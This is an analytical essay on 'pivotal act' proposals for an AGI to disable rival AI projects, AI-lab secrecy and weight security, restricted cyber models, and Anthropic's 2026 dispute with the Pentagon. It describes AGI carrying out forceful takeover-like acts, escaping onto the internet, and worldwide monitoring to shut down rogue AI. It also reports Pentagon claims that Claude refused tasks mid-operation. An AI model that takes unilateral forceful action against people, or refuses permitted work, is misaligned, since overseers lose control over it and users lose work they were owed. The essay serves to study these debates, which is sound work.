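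In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky (2022) shortened the example to "burn all GPUs". He did not advocate burning the chips. He thought that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, would be needlessly difficult to align if it had to hunt them down all over the world. He meant the example as a "mild overestimate" of the power an AGI would need to prevent somebody else from destroying the world within six months or three years. Every pivotal act he knew of was too extreme for acceptable public discussion, so he chose one he could honestly say he did not advocate. He added that if burning all GPUs were the least that would work, it would be the correct answer and he could not make that denial.

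He therefore rejected that particular act, but any substitute would still have to be nearly as powerful. Burning the chips once would not be enough, because factories could make more, so the AGI would also have to keep anyone from rebuilding.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He considered this a great improvement because he thought existing methods were almost certain to kill everyone. A government that did not share that premise would see only a private group willing to risk a billion deaths.

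### Why one safe AI may not be enough

The argument for stopping the other projects has four steps:

1. More and more groups will become able to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods.
2. A single unsafe AGI could kill everyone.
3. A safe AGI that only does harmless work leaves the other groups free to continue.
4. The first group with a safe AGI must therefore use it to stop the others while they are still few.

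In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others could too. He argued that an agreement among the powerful actors to hold back would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. He gave the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe, but building one would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders he thought contemptuous of AGI safety, from destroying the world six months later.

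He also argued that "there are no pivotal weak acts". An AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop everyone else, and if people could stop the other projects without a powerful AI, they could already do so. The builders would therefore have to run a machine capable of killing everyone and rely on its design to prevent that, as engineers rely on a reactor's design to prevent a meltdown. They could not practise the act, because other people would notice the first failure.

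*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* treats stopping rival AI projects as the obvious use for a safe AGI, on the condition that it makes sense to build one at all. Someone who accepts the first three steps could instead conclude that nobody should build AGI until the world has a way to control it.

### What the intention does before anyone acts

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that he had heard this argument from dozens of people. Some were joking, but at least a dozen insisted that they meant it. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody would probably build an unsafe one if other projects continued. But he rejected the fourth step, because he thought that "the world", rather than the winning group, would be allowing them to continue. He argued that a company with an AGI would not have to shut down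 its rivals itself. On the way to AGI, it would probably develop other abilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible. Those outsiders could then help to regulate the technology.

Critch also thought that merely planning to use force would do harm for years before anyone used it. He used "force" to mean methods that violate, or threaten to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. His examples included hacking into competitors' systems to erase their data, sending out tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flooding the media with automated campaigns against them, and threatening them until they shut down.

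A company that planned to stop rival AI projects by force would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. As it grew and its staff knew each other less well, they would begin to suspect that colleagues with different opinions were likely to betray the plan. Other institutions would not want to work with it. Rivals would hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and take more risks to build AGI first. If the company did build AGI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

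Critch had no record of such a company to check these predictions against. As far as he could tell, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not hold this view. The Manhattan Project gives mixed evidence. Its staff worked together well enough to build a bomb, but they shared a wartime enemy, which a company in peacetime would not have. Even so, Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave secrets to the Soviet Union because he feared an American monopoly. Critch described a similar danger in a later post, writing that a chief executive who hires people willing to attack other companies for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will "slip out with a thumb drive" and turn an AGI against the company.

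The 2013 race model supports Critch's point about rivals. In the model, teams take fewer precautions the more they mind losing, and a team has good reason to mind losing if it expects the winner to destroy its computers.

One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch's later post, thought that a company's prior intentions would hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would talk the company out of a foolish act or into a wise one it had opposed. Rivals could foresee this, so they would not react to the company's stated plans. But those plans would affect hiring and trust before any AGI existed to give advice. If the commenter is right, rivals also have more to fear, because no company close to AGI could credibly promise to leave them alone.

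Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI had escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation was building one unsafely. He objected only to AGI developers planning to build these weapons. Similarly, a city may need officials who can close a dangerous factory, but it would be unwise to give that power to the owner of a competing factory.

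### Sharing the work among institutions

In June 2022, Critch proposed in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many institutions could bring about a decisive change together. His example was an "AI immune system". The internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics, to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Critch called this a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. He thought a process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because nobody would fear that one group was about to change the whole world. He did not predict that it would succeed.

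In the first comment under the post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters and monitor every computer, what violence countries would suffer if they refused, and whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans were, and he thought Critch's plan seemed milder only because it was vague.

Other commenters raised technical objections. One, who had spent a career in hardware and software systems, believed that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need a chemical warhead. The network would then fire missiles at suspicious computers, some of them perhaps in China or Russia, and a false alarm could start a war. Another commenter doubted that anyone could build the detector. An imprecise one would shut down ordinary computers or miss rogue AIs, while a precise one would need constant updates to recognise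 new AIs, and a rogue AI could attack the people or machines supplying the updates.

Yudkowsky's questions apply equally to a company that acts alone, and a shared system can at least have checks on its use. For example, five states might each judge alarms independently, approving 90 per cent of real emergencies in time and 10 per cent of false alarms. If one state could act alone, it would act on one false alarm in ten. If all five had to agree, they would act on only one false alarm in 100,000, but on just 59 per cent of real emergencies. If three votes were enough, they would act on 99 per cent of real emergencies and fewer than 1 per cent of false alarms. Real states would do worse, because allies share intelligence and tend to make the same mistakes.

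### Whether governments could act in time

A commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favoured a pivotal act generally thought that most organisations did not take the danger seriously, so it was no use telling them that the United Nations should deal with it. The commenter thought these people were more pessimistic than Critch about persuading institutions, and had not made the logical mistake he claimed they had. Another commenter suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other, so a group with less of one needs more of the other. Critch welcomed this as better than treating them as a choice between two options.

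In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares shared this pessimism. He would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, but he argued that because none existed, the task would fall to whoever was there at the time. He supported modest efforts at coordination but thought a single global project was unattainable.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, and Haydn Belfield argued about timing in the comments under Soares's post. Bensinger expected only one to five years between the first AI that could match top scientists and AIs that no scientist could match. He pointed out that AIs playing the board game Go had taken less than a year to go from being unable to beat a professional to being unbeatable by any professional. He thought most hopes for governance depended on a gap of something more like fifty years.

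Belfield replied that states had moved faster than that on weapons. Strategists had largely worked out the ideas behind deterrence by about 1960, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit nuclear arms in 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and states signed it in 1972. New START, a later nuclear treaty, took about two years. He expected major states to be able to build dangerous AI before small groups could, so the major states could agree first and then keep the technology from spreading.

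Belfield's examples suggest that fifty years is too pessimistic, but they don't show that governments could meet a one-year deadline. New START's negotiators could build on the inspection methods of the earlier treaty it replaced. The biological weapons treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. A quick agreement without inspections would do little to stop a project willing to cheat, which is the kind Yudkowsky feared.

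Bensinger also worried that disapproval would stop people from thinking about the problem. In his reply to Critch's June post, he distinguished actions less likely to *cause* harm from actions less likely to be *followed* by harm. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked some tests, which prevented harm from faulty ones, but he thought the lack of testing did much more damage. Similarly, a careful AI company that gave up the idea of a pivotal act might do less harm itself but fail to prevent everyone's death. He feared that if nobody discussed such acts in advance, a company that needed one would improvise it at the last minute.

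This is a good reason for scholars to study the subject, but Critch's main objection was to AI companies that intend to use force against rivals. A company can renounce force while outsiders debate when it would be justified. The two won't be completely separate, because the companies' employees read the debates and some will join them.

The commenters also disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being what saved the future. One of his opponents, who expected more gradual change, gave about the same chance to acts deliberately planned to be pivotal. Many small measures have time to add up if AI improves gradually, but together they may matter less than one project's choices if that project suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest.

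### Giving the power back

Soares accepted that a small group should not decide how everyone will live. He wanted such a group to end the immediate danger and then hand all lasting decisions to a process that left room for moral progress. He wrote that it would be a tragedy for a modern society to fix its values in place for ever, as it would have been for the Romans.

Soares was optimistic that the group would give up its power. He said that all the serious alignment researchers he knew of were trying to avoid imposing their own values, and he thought that people competent enough to align an AGI would probably also be wise enough to share control. But the Manhattan Project's scientists were extremely competent, and they did not control how the government used the bomb. At an AI company, the decision may likewise belong to the owners, or to a state that has seized the machine, rather than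 to the researchers.

Outsiders also could not verify the promise in advance, and the group itself would judge when the danger was over. Samantha Atkins raised the same problem in 2000, when Leitl proposed to suppress dangerous research for a limited time. Soares's plan has a different purpose from conquest, but other people would be just as unable to refuse it until the group gave up its power.

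### Defence and deterrence

Another commenter under Critch's April post questioned whether safety required stopping the other projects. The commenter suggested that a safe AGI could produce vaccines against engineered viruses. It could also threaten to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, which would break fewer norms than shutting them all down beforehand. It could help rivals trade and compromise, while its owners used their commercial advantage to stay ahead peacefully.

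The commenter later agreed that attack is often easier than defence, and added that a careful project might spend so much time on safety that a careless one overtook it. Deterrence also requires the power to destroy a rival's system, and the rival has to know about that power. The leading company would therefore still have something like a weapon, though it would promise to use it only in response to an attack.

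How well defence works depends on the attack. Hospitals can prepare for a virus that spreads over several weeks. But Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* was an AGI that secretly filled people's bodies with microscopic machines and killed everyone within the same second. Defenders would have to detect the preparations, because no one would be left to respond afterwards. If an unsafe AGI could do this, defence would need much of the worldwide monitoring that made Yudkowsky suspicious of Critch's idea of an immune system.

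### A company with a six-month lead

In one hypothetical case, a company's AGI has passed every safety test its staff could devise. Three rivals will have AGIs in six months and are taking fewer precautions. Two are in the same country as the company, and the third is abroad, where its government protects it.

| Choice | Who decides | How rivals may respond | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
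| Disable the rivals | The few people who control the AGI | Hide their computers, cut precautions or seek military protection if they suspect the plan; retaliate if they survive | The attack misses one project, or the AGI is less safe than it seemed |
| Show evidence to governments | Officials in each country | At home, obey or lobby against new rules; abroad, suspect a trick or speed up | Governments take longer than six months |
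| Strengthen defences | Everyone who adopts them | Continue their work, and perhaps adopt the defences too | An unsafe AGI finds an attack that nobody prepared for |

If an AI company thought its rivals' projects were dangerous, disabling them could be the quickest course, but only the company would have judged whether the danger justified it. Attacking a laboratory in a nuclear-armed state could also start a war.

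If the company goes to governments, its own government might order the two domestic rivals to stop within weeks. The foreign rival is harder to stop, because its government would have to believe the evidence and trust that the company will stop too. An official who sees from the evidence what an AGI can do may instead decide that his own country needs it first. Szilárd and Einstein's warning to Roosevelt about a German bomb eventually led to an American one.

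Better defences are the least threatening choice, and the company can begin on them without anyone's permission. But an AGI that finds software weaknesses for people to repair can also find them for an attack. A foreign government that could not see inside the company would have trouble telling whether the AGI was being used for defence or attack. The company could reduce suspicion by also sending the repairs to its rivals.

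The company can work on evidence and defences at the same time, and governments could still use force later. If the company attacks first, it will probably lose the governments' cooperation. As an invented example, suppose that evidence and defences together would prevent disaster 40 per cent of the time, and that disabling the rivals would prevent it 55 per cent of the time. Force looks better once the company has won the race. But if the company had to adopt the plan years earlier, when it had only a one in four chance of winning, the plan adds less than four percentage points to the world's chance of survival. In the other three-quarters of cases somebody else wins, and fear of the company may have led them to take more risks. If that fear lowers the chance of survival in those cases by more than five points, the plan does more harm than good.

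The company could avoid this problem by keeping the plan secret, but Critch expected departing staff to reveal it. The company could also wait until it had won before considering force, but it might then have to improvise hastily, as Bensinger feared.

### Later positions

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* who had been sceptical of Critch's view admitted a year or so later that they had been somewhat wrong. Governments had moved slightly closer to stopping research into more capable AI, though they had not banned it and the commenter did not expect them to.

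By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were publicly asking governments to act, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI. The online discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an essay about the book, includes a machine-written summary that lists the book's demands as control of computing power by treaty, a ban on research that would make AI more capable and, if necessary, "neutralizing rogue datacenters".

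This position is closer to Critch's than the 2022 arguments were, because states would decide whether to use force and would announce the rules in advance. It also doesn't require a safe AGI, which Yudkowsky had thought existing methods could not produce. But it still depends on force, and on persuading the institutions that he and Soares had expected to be too slow. A country that had not joined the treaty could regard a strike on one of its data centres as an act of war.

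## Secrecy, guarded models and defence customers at safety-minded companies, 2015 to 2026

Nobody arguing about pivotal acts had a machine that could carry one out, but some organisations that set out to make AI safe have adopted practices familiar from weapons programmes. Their leaders have kept research secret, planned defences against spies, limited who may use their models and taken contracts from armed forces.

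A critic may see these practices as militarisation, meaning that the organisations' work increasingly serves military power. A defender may see ordinary caution, since anyone with a dangerous technology would lock it up, as virus laboratories do. Because the practices are common among both military and merely cautious organisations, they prove little by themselves, as with military ancestry. It therefore helps to ask what reason the leaders gave for each practice and whether civilian organisations do the same.

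### Altman's "Manhattan Project for AI"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk. He wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should "start a Manhattan Project for AI". The result was OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Musk eventually sued Altman, and many of the founders' emails became public in the case, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

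In his email, Altman argued briefly for getting there first, although he did not explain why Google would do the job worse. The rest of his proposal was less warlike than its name. According to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers, and he wanted the technology to belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. The American government never intended that for the atomic bomb. Altman seems to have borrowed the Manhattan Project's concentration of talent and its race against a rival, but not its purpose. People often use the name this way for civilian work, as in calls for a Manhattan Project against cancer.

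Other emails show more concern with power. In an early plan, Altman wanted the laboratory to build a general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", according to the Tech Emails collection. A colleague later agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". So the founders wanted to be first partly to stop a rival from ruling everyone. To DeepMind, a new laboratory hiring the best researchers to get ahead would have looked like a threat regardless of its founders' fears.

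The founders also wanted regulation, but not immediately. In June 2015 Altman suggested holding back a letter on the subject until the laboratory was under way, and Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

In a later account of its founding, OpenAI wrote that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI", while repeating that its mission was to benefit all of humanity. The remark about the U.S. is better evidence of a strategic aim than the words "Manhattan Project", because in it OpenAI named a country that should stay ahead.

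### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's leaders made this promise, which would be very odd in an arms race, because they feared that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race without time for precautions.

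In the 2013 race model, a promise like this should lower the risk. It removes a competitor when the race is most dangerous, and a team that is ready to help a rival presumably doesn't much mind the rival's success. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough, and its staff would have a strong incentive to find faults. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, because OpenAI thought advocacy alone would achieve too little, so it would have to compete hard until it stopped to help a rival.

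The drug company Merck did something similar in 2021. It gave up its own Covid-19 vaccines in January after poor results, and in March it agreed to help manufacture the vaccine of its competitor Johnson & Johnson. Britain also merged its atomic bomb project into the American one in 1943, but it was joining an ally against a common enemy. OpenAI did not require the careful project to come from a particular country.

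OpenAI now gives the promise less prominence. *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited it as a guard against racing, but Euronews (2026) reported that the company left it out of its April 2026 principles. That month Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody had the ring. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. Commercial pressure explains these changes at least as well as militarisation could, since few investors want a company that has promised to stop competing.

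### Secret research at MIRI

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason Soares gave for secrecy in MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) could also apply at a weapons laboratory. MIRI's researchers were trying to become less confused about what alignment is, and they couldn't tell in advance whether their ideas would also help other people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated the problem with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the errors in a calculation but does not make computers faster, so MIRI should publish widely if its discoveries were like that. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a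 picture of a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. If MIRI's discoveries were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up dangerous work years later.

Soares also argued that secrecy helped researchers concentrate. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time and helped them little. Soares compared such ideas to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced the subject to a few equations. As a civilian parallel, he offered "stealth mode", in which the founders of a start-up work out of public view.

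Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). OpenAI had already predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

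MIRI's researchers imposed secrecy on themselves and could end it when they liked, whereas physicists at Los Alamos had no such choice. From outside, the two kinds of secrecy are hard to distinguish. Belfield advised people looking for evidence of a race to watch whether leading researchers stop publishing. Anyone who applied that test to MIRI in 2018 would have seen a warning sign, although much of the reason for its secrecy was that its staff wanted to think without interruption.

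### Guarding the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief avoids the training cost and can use the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring.

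RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. It then described five security levels, each including the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor logins, regular software updates, a commercial cloud provider's protections |
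| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access, searches for hidden devices, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Vetting of investors, tests of employees' integrity, four independent layers |
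| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no link to the outside world, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

Adding layers greatly improves security if the layers are independent. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two is one in 100, through four one in 10,000, and through eight one in 100 million. The layers are not independent if one bribed administrator can open several of them, which is one reason the higher levels include so much staff vetting.

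The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures in SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about whether companies had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need the national security community's help to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, starts to turn SL5 into requirements that a data centre could follow.

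*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme from weights to research know-how, which is harder to guard because people can pass it on in a short conversation. Its central measure is compartmentalisation, which means people learn only what they need for their work. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project on the same principle. At the two highest levels, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

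The lower security levels are ordinary business practice. RAND noted that most leading AI developers may already follow them, and banks have long taken similar measures. SL5 has few close civilian parallels, but one that comes near is Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. Governments classify its centrifuge technology because similar machines can make material for bombs. Heavy security at an AI company may likewise show only that someone thinks theft would be dangerous.

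### Models for approved users

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also limited who could use some of their finished models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, first offered Claude Mythos Preview through a restricted pilot programme. The model is skilled at finding flaws in software, and defenders gain from hearing about such flaws first because they can repair them before attackers use them to break in.

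Some of the pilot's participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic did not publish the flaws' severity or the number repaired. The consulting firm Booz Allen said one of its analysts had used the model to review eight working systems, with 138 code repositories, in 12 days. Reviews of that size had previously taken larger teams several months.

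Anthropic later opened a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, to cybersecurity teams in the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud. The teams must pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further conditions. Once approved, they can also use the model on material covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology.

OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would reserve the full cyber functions for a small group of testers.

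Civilian institutions routinely restrict access to dangerous materials and information. American laboratories must register with the government to keep anthrax, and pharmacists may sell morphine only on prescription. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the manufacturer privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. Both militarisation and caution would therefore lead a company to limit access.

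A company's rule for choosing users is better evidence of its purpose. A company concerned only with careless or malicious use would approve competent defenders in any country, while a supplier of national power would turn foreigners away. Anthropic's government service is for American public bodies, but this is weak evidence of a national motive because the cloud it runs on exists for American government work. OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI is sharing the technology more widely than a national weapons programme would, but these partners are all allies of the United States.

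### Defence customers

A company can guard its models without selling them to armed forces, so caution about releasing models does not explain defence contracts. OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. It said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the tools it was developing with DARPA to protect open-source software. Many civilian companies have military customers, including sellers of office software and cloud storage.

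In 2025 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI. Anthropic signed its contract in July, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI published principles for this work in July 2026. The company said its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, Broadband Breakfast reported. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and said the role of AI companies is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

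### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was willing to do some military work. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, and American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But it kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", while Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its dates for the early part of the dispute from the appeals court's opinion.

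| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth tells his department to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
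| 27 August | A federal court in California rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington rules against Anthropic, two to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government asks the full court to refuse |

The supply chain risk label lets the department bar a company's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Officials normally reserve the label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, as Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out.

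Hegseth had relied on two laws that define the risk differently, so the courts could reach opposite results. The danger must come from an "adversary" under a military procurement law, but may come from "any person" under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the military procurement law and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. She found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company. The Washington court upheld the designation under the 2018 act, and its majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements on safety.

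The Pentagon mainly argued that a model with built-in limits might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and cause deaths. According to its evidence, Claude had declined to help some researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that one possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority found the Pentagon's fear reasonable and held that the 2018 act did not require malice from Anthropic, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. Anthropic had by then resolved the reported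 refusals.

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even those with no hostile motive. It also complained that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority had treated that omission as harmless. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 act did require malicious intent.

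Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank filed an opposing brief that cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government argued that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

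The order under the 2018 act remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as binding. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon expected to complete that move by October and had begun to use advanced models tuned for military work. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that his department did not use Claude for "war activities". According to Freedom Bunker, he also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much wider than the two bans in the court's account, so the sides apparently disagree even about what Anthropic refused.

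The Pentagon has a fair point that officers need to know before an operation whether their equipment will work, and a rifle maker does not keep a veto over battles. Many people would also prefer an elected government to decide how a country fights. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy elsewhere, and the Pentagon went further by stopping other companies from using Claude in their work for it. Yudkowsky had warned in 2002 that commanders would want a docile tool, and in 2026 the Pentagon cited a model's refusals as evidence of a security risk.

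OpenAI's stated limits on weapons and surveillance sound much like Anthropic's, so it is not obvious why the Pentagon could work with OpenAI but not with Anthropic. The contracts may be worded differently in ways that matter to military lawyers. If Judge Lin is right, the reason was Anthropic's public criticism.

### Which practices point to militarisation

Secrecy, guards and limited releases are weak evidence of militarisation, because a civilian company with a model worth stealing would probably have them too. Defence sales are stronger evidence, because no safety rule obliges a company to take military customers. By taking them, OpenAI and Anthropic each became, to some degree, suppliers of military power. But the sales may just be ordinary commerce, since armed forces also buy lorries and office software. Anthropic's $200 million contract was worth about a quarter of one per cent of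 the $81.3 billion that, according to Adevărul, the company raised when it joined the stock market in November 2026. With so much money from other sources, Anthropic does not have to organise itself around the Pentagon's needs.

The most useful evidence is who decides what the product may do. In a weapons programme the armed forces set the requirements, and an engineer who objects to a use can only resign. Anthropic objected, lost its military contracts and, by its own estimate, missed out on billions of dollars of business. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Pentagon directed the company. But the refusal had a limited effect on the use of AI in war, because the Pentagon had other suppliers.

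What developers train a model to do also helps show whether it resembles a weapon. A general-purpose model with an army among its users is like a lorry, while one trained to choose targets is much more like a weapon, even if both began as copies of the same program. The Pentagon's military-tuned models could be either, since an army may want a model trained on its supply regulations as well as one that plans attacks.

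Companies' security would be better evidence for the comparison with weapons programmes if governments began to provide it. RAND expects companies to need government help to protect their models from the most capable states. A company that accepted this help might find it harder to refuse a contract term the way Anthropic did, because the government it was refusing could also be guarding its models and vetting its staff.

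## Whether safety research should be shared or guarded

A company that restricts access to its models still has to decide whether to publish its safety research. If the research prevents accidents, the company has good reason to share it with everyone, including its rivals. But the same research may make AI more useful to an army, and a government may then want to keep it secret, as it would a new missile guidance system.

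### Alignment as a strategic technology

The argument for guarding alignment research has three steps:

1. Armed forces field only systems they can rely on.
2. Alignment makes AI systems do what their operators want.
3. Progress in alignment therefore strengthens whoever has it.

The claim about armed forces is too strong. For nearly two years after the attack on Pearl Harbor, American submarines carried Mark 14 torpedoes, which often ran too deep or failed to explode. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, expects armed forces to be just as hasty with AI. He said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He thought fatal mistakes "will happen repeatedly" until a catastrophe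 made everyone reconsider.

The weaker claim that a more reliable system is useful for more tasks is easier to defend. If an AI must complete ten steps and gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it finishes the job about 35 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes about 90 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore turn a system that is too unreliable to use into one an officer would use. The Pentagon's complaint that Claude might refuse an order in the middle of an operation also shows how much officers care about reliability.

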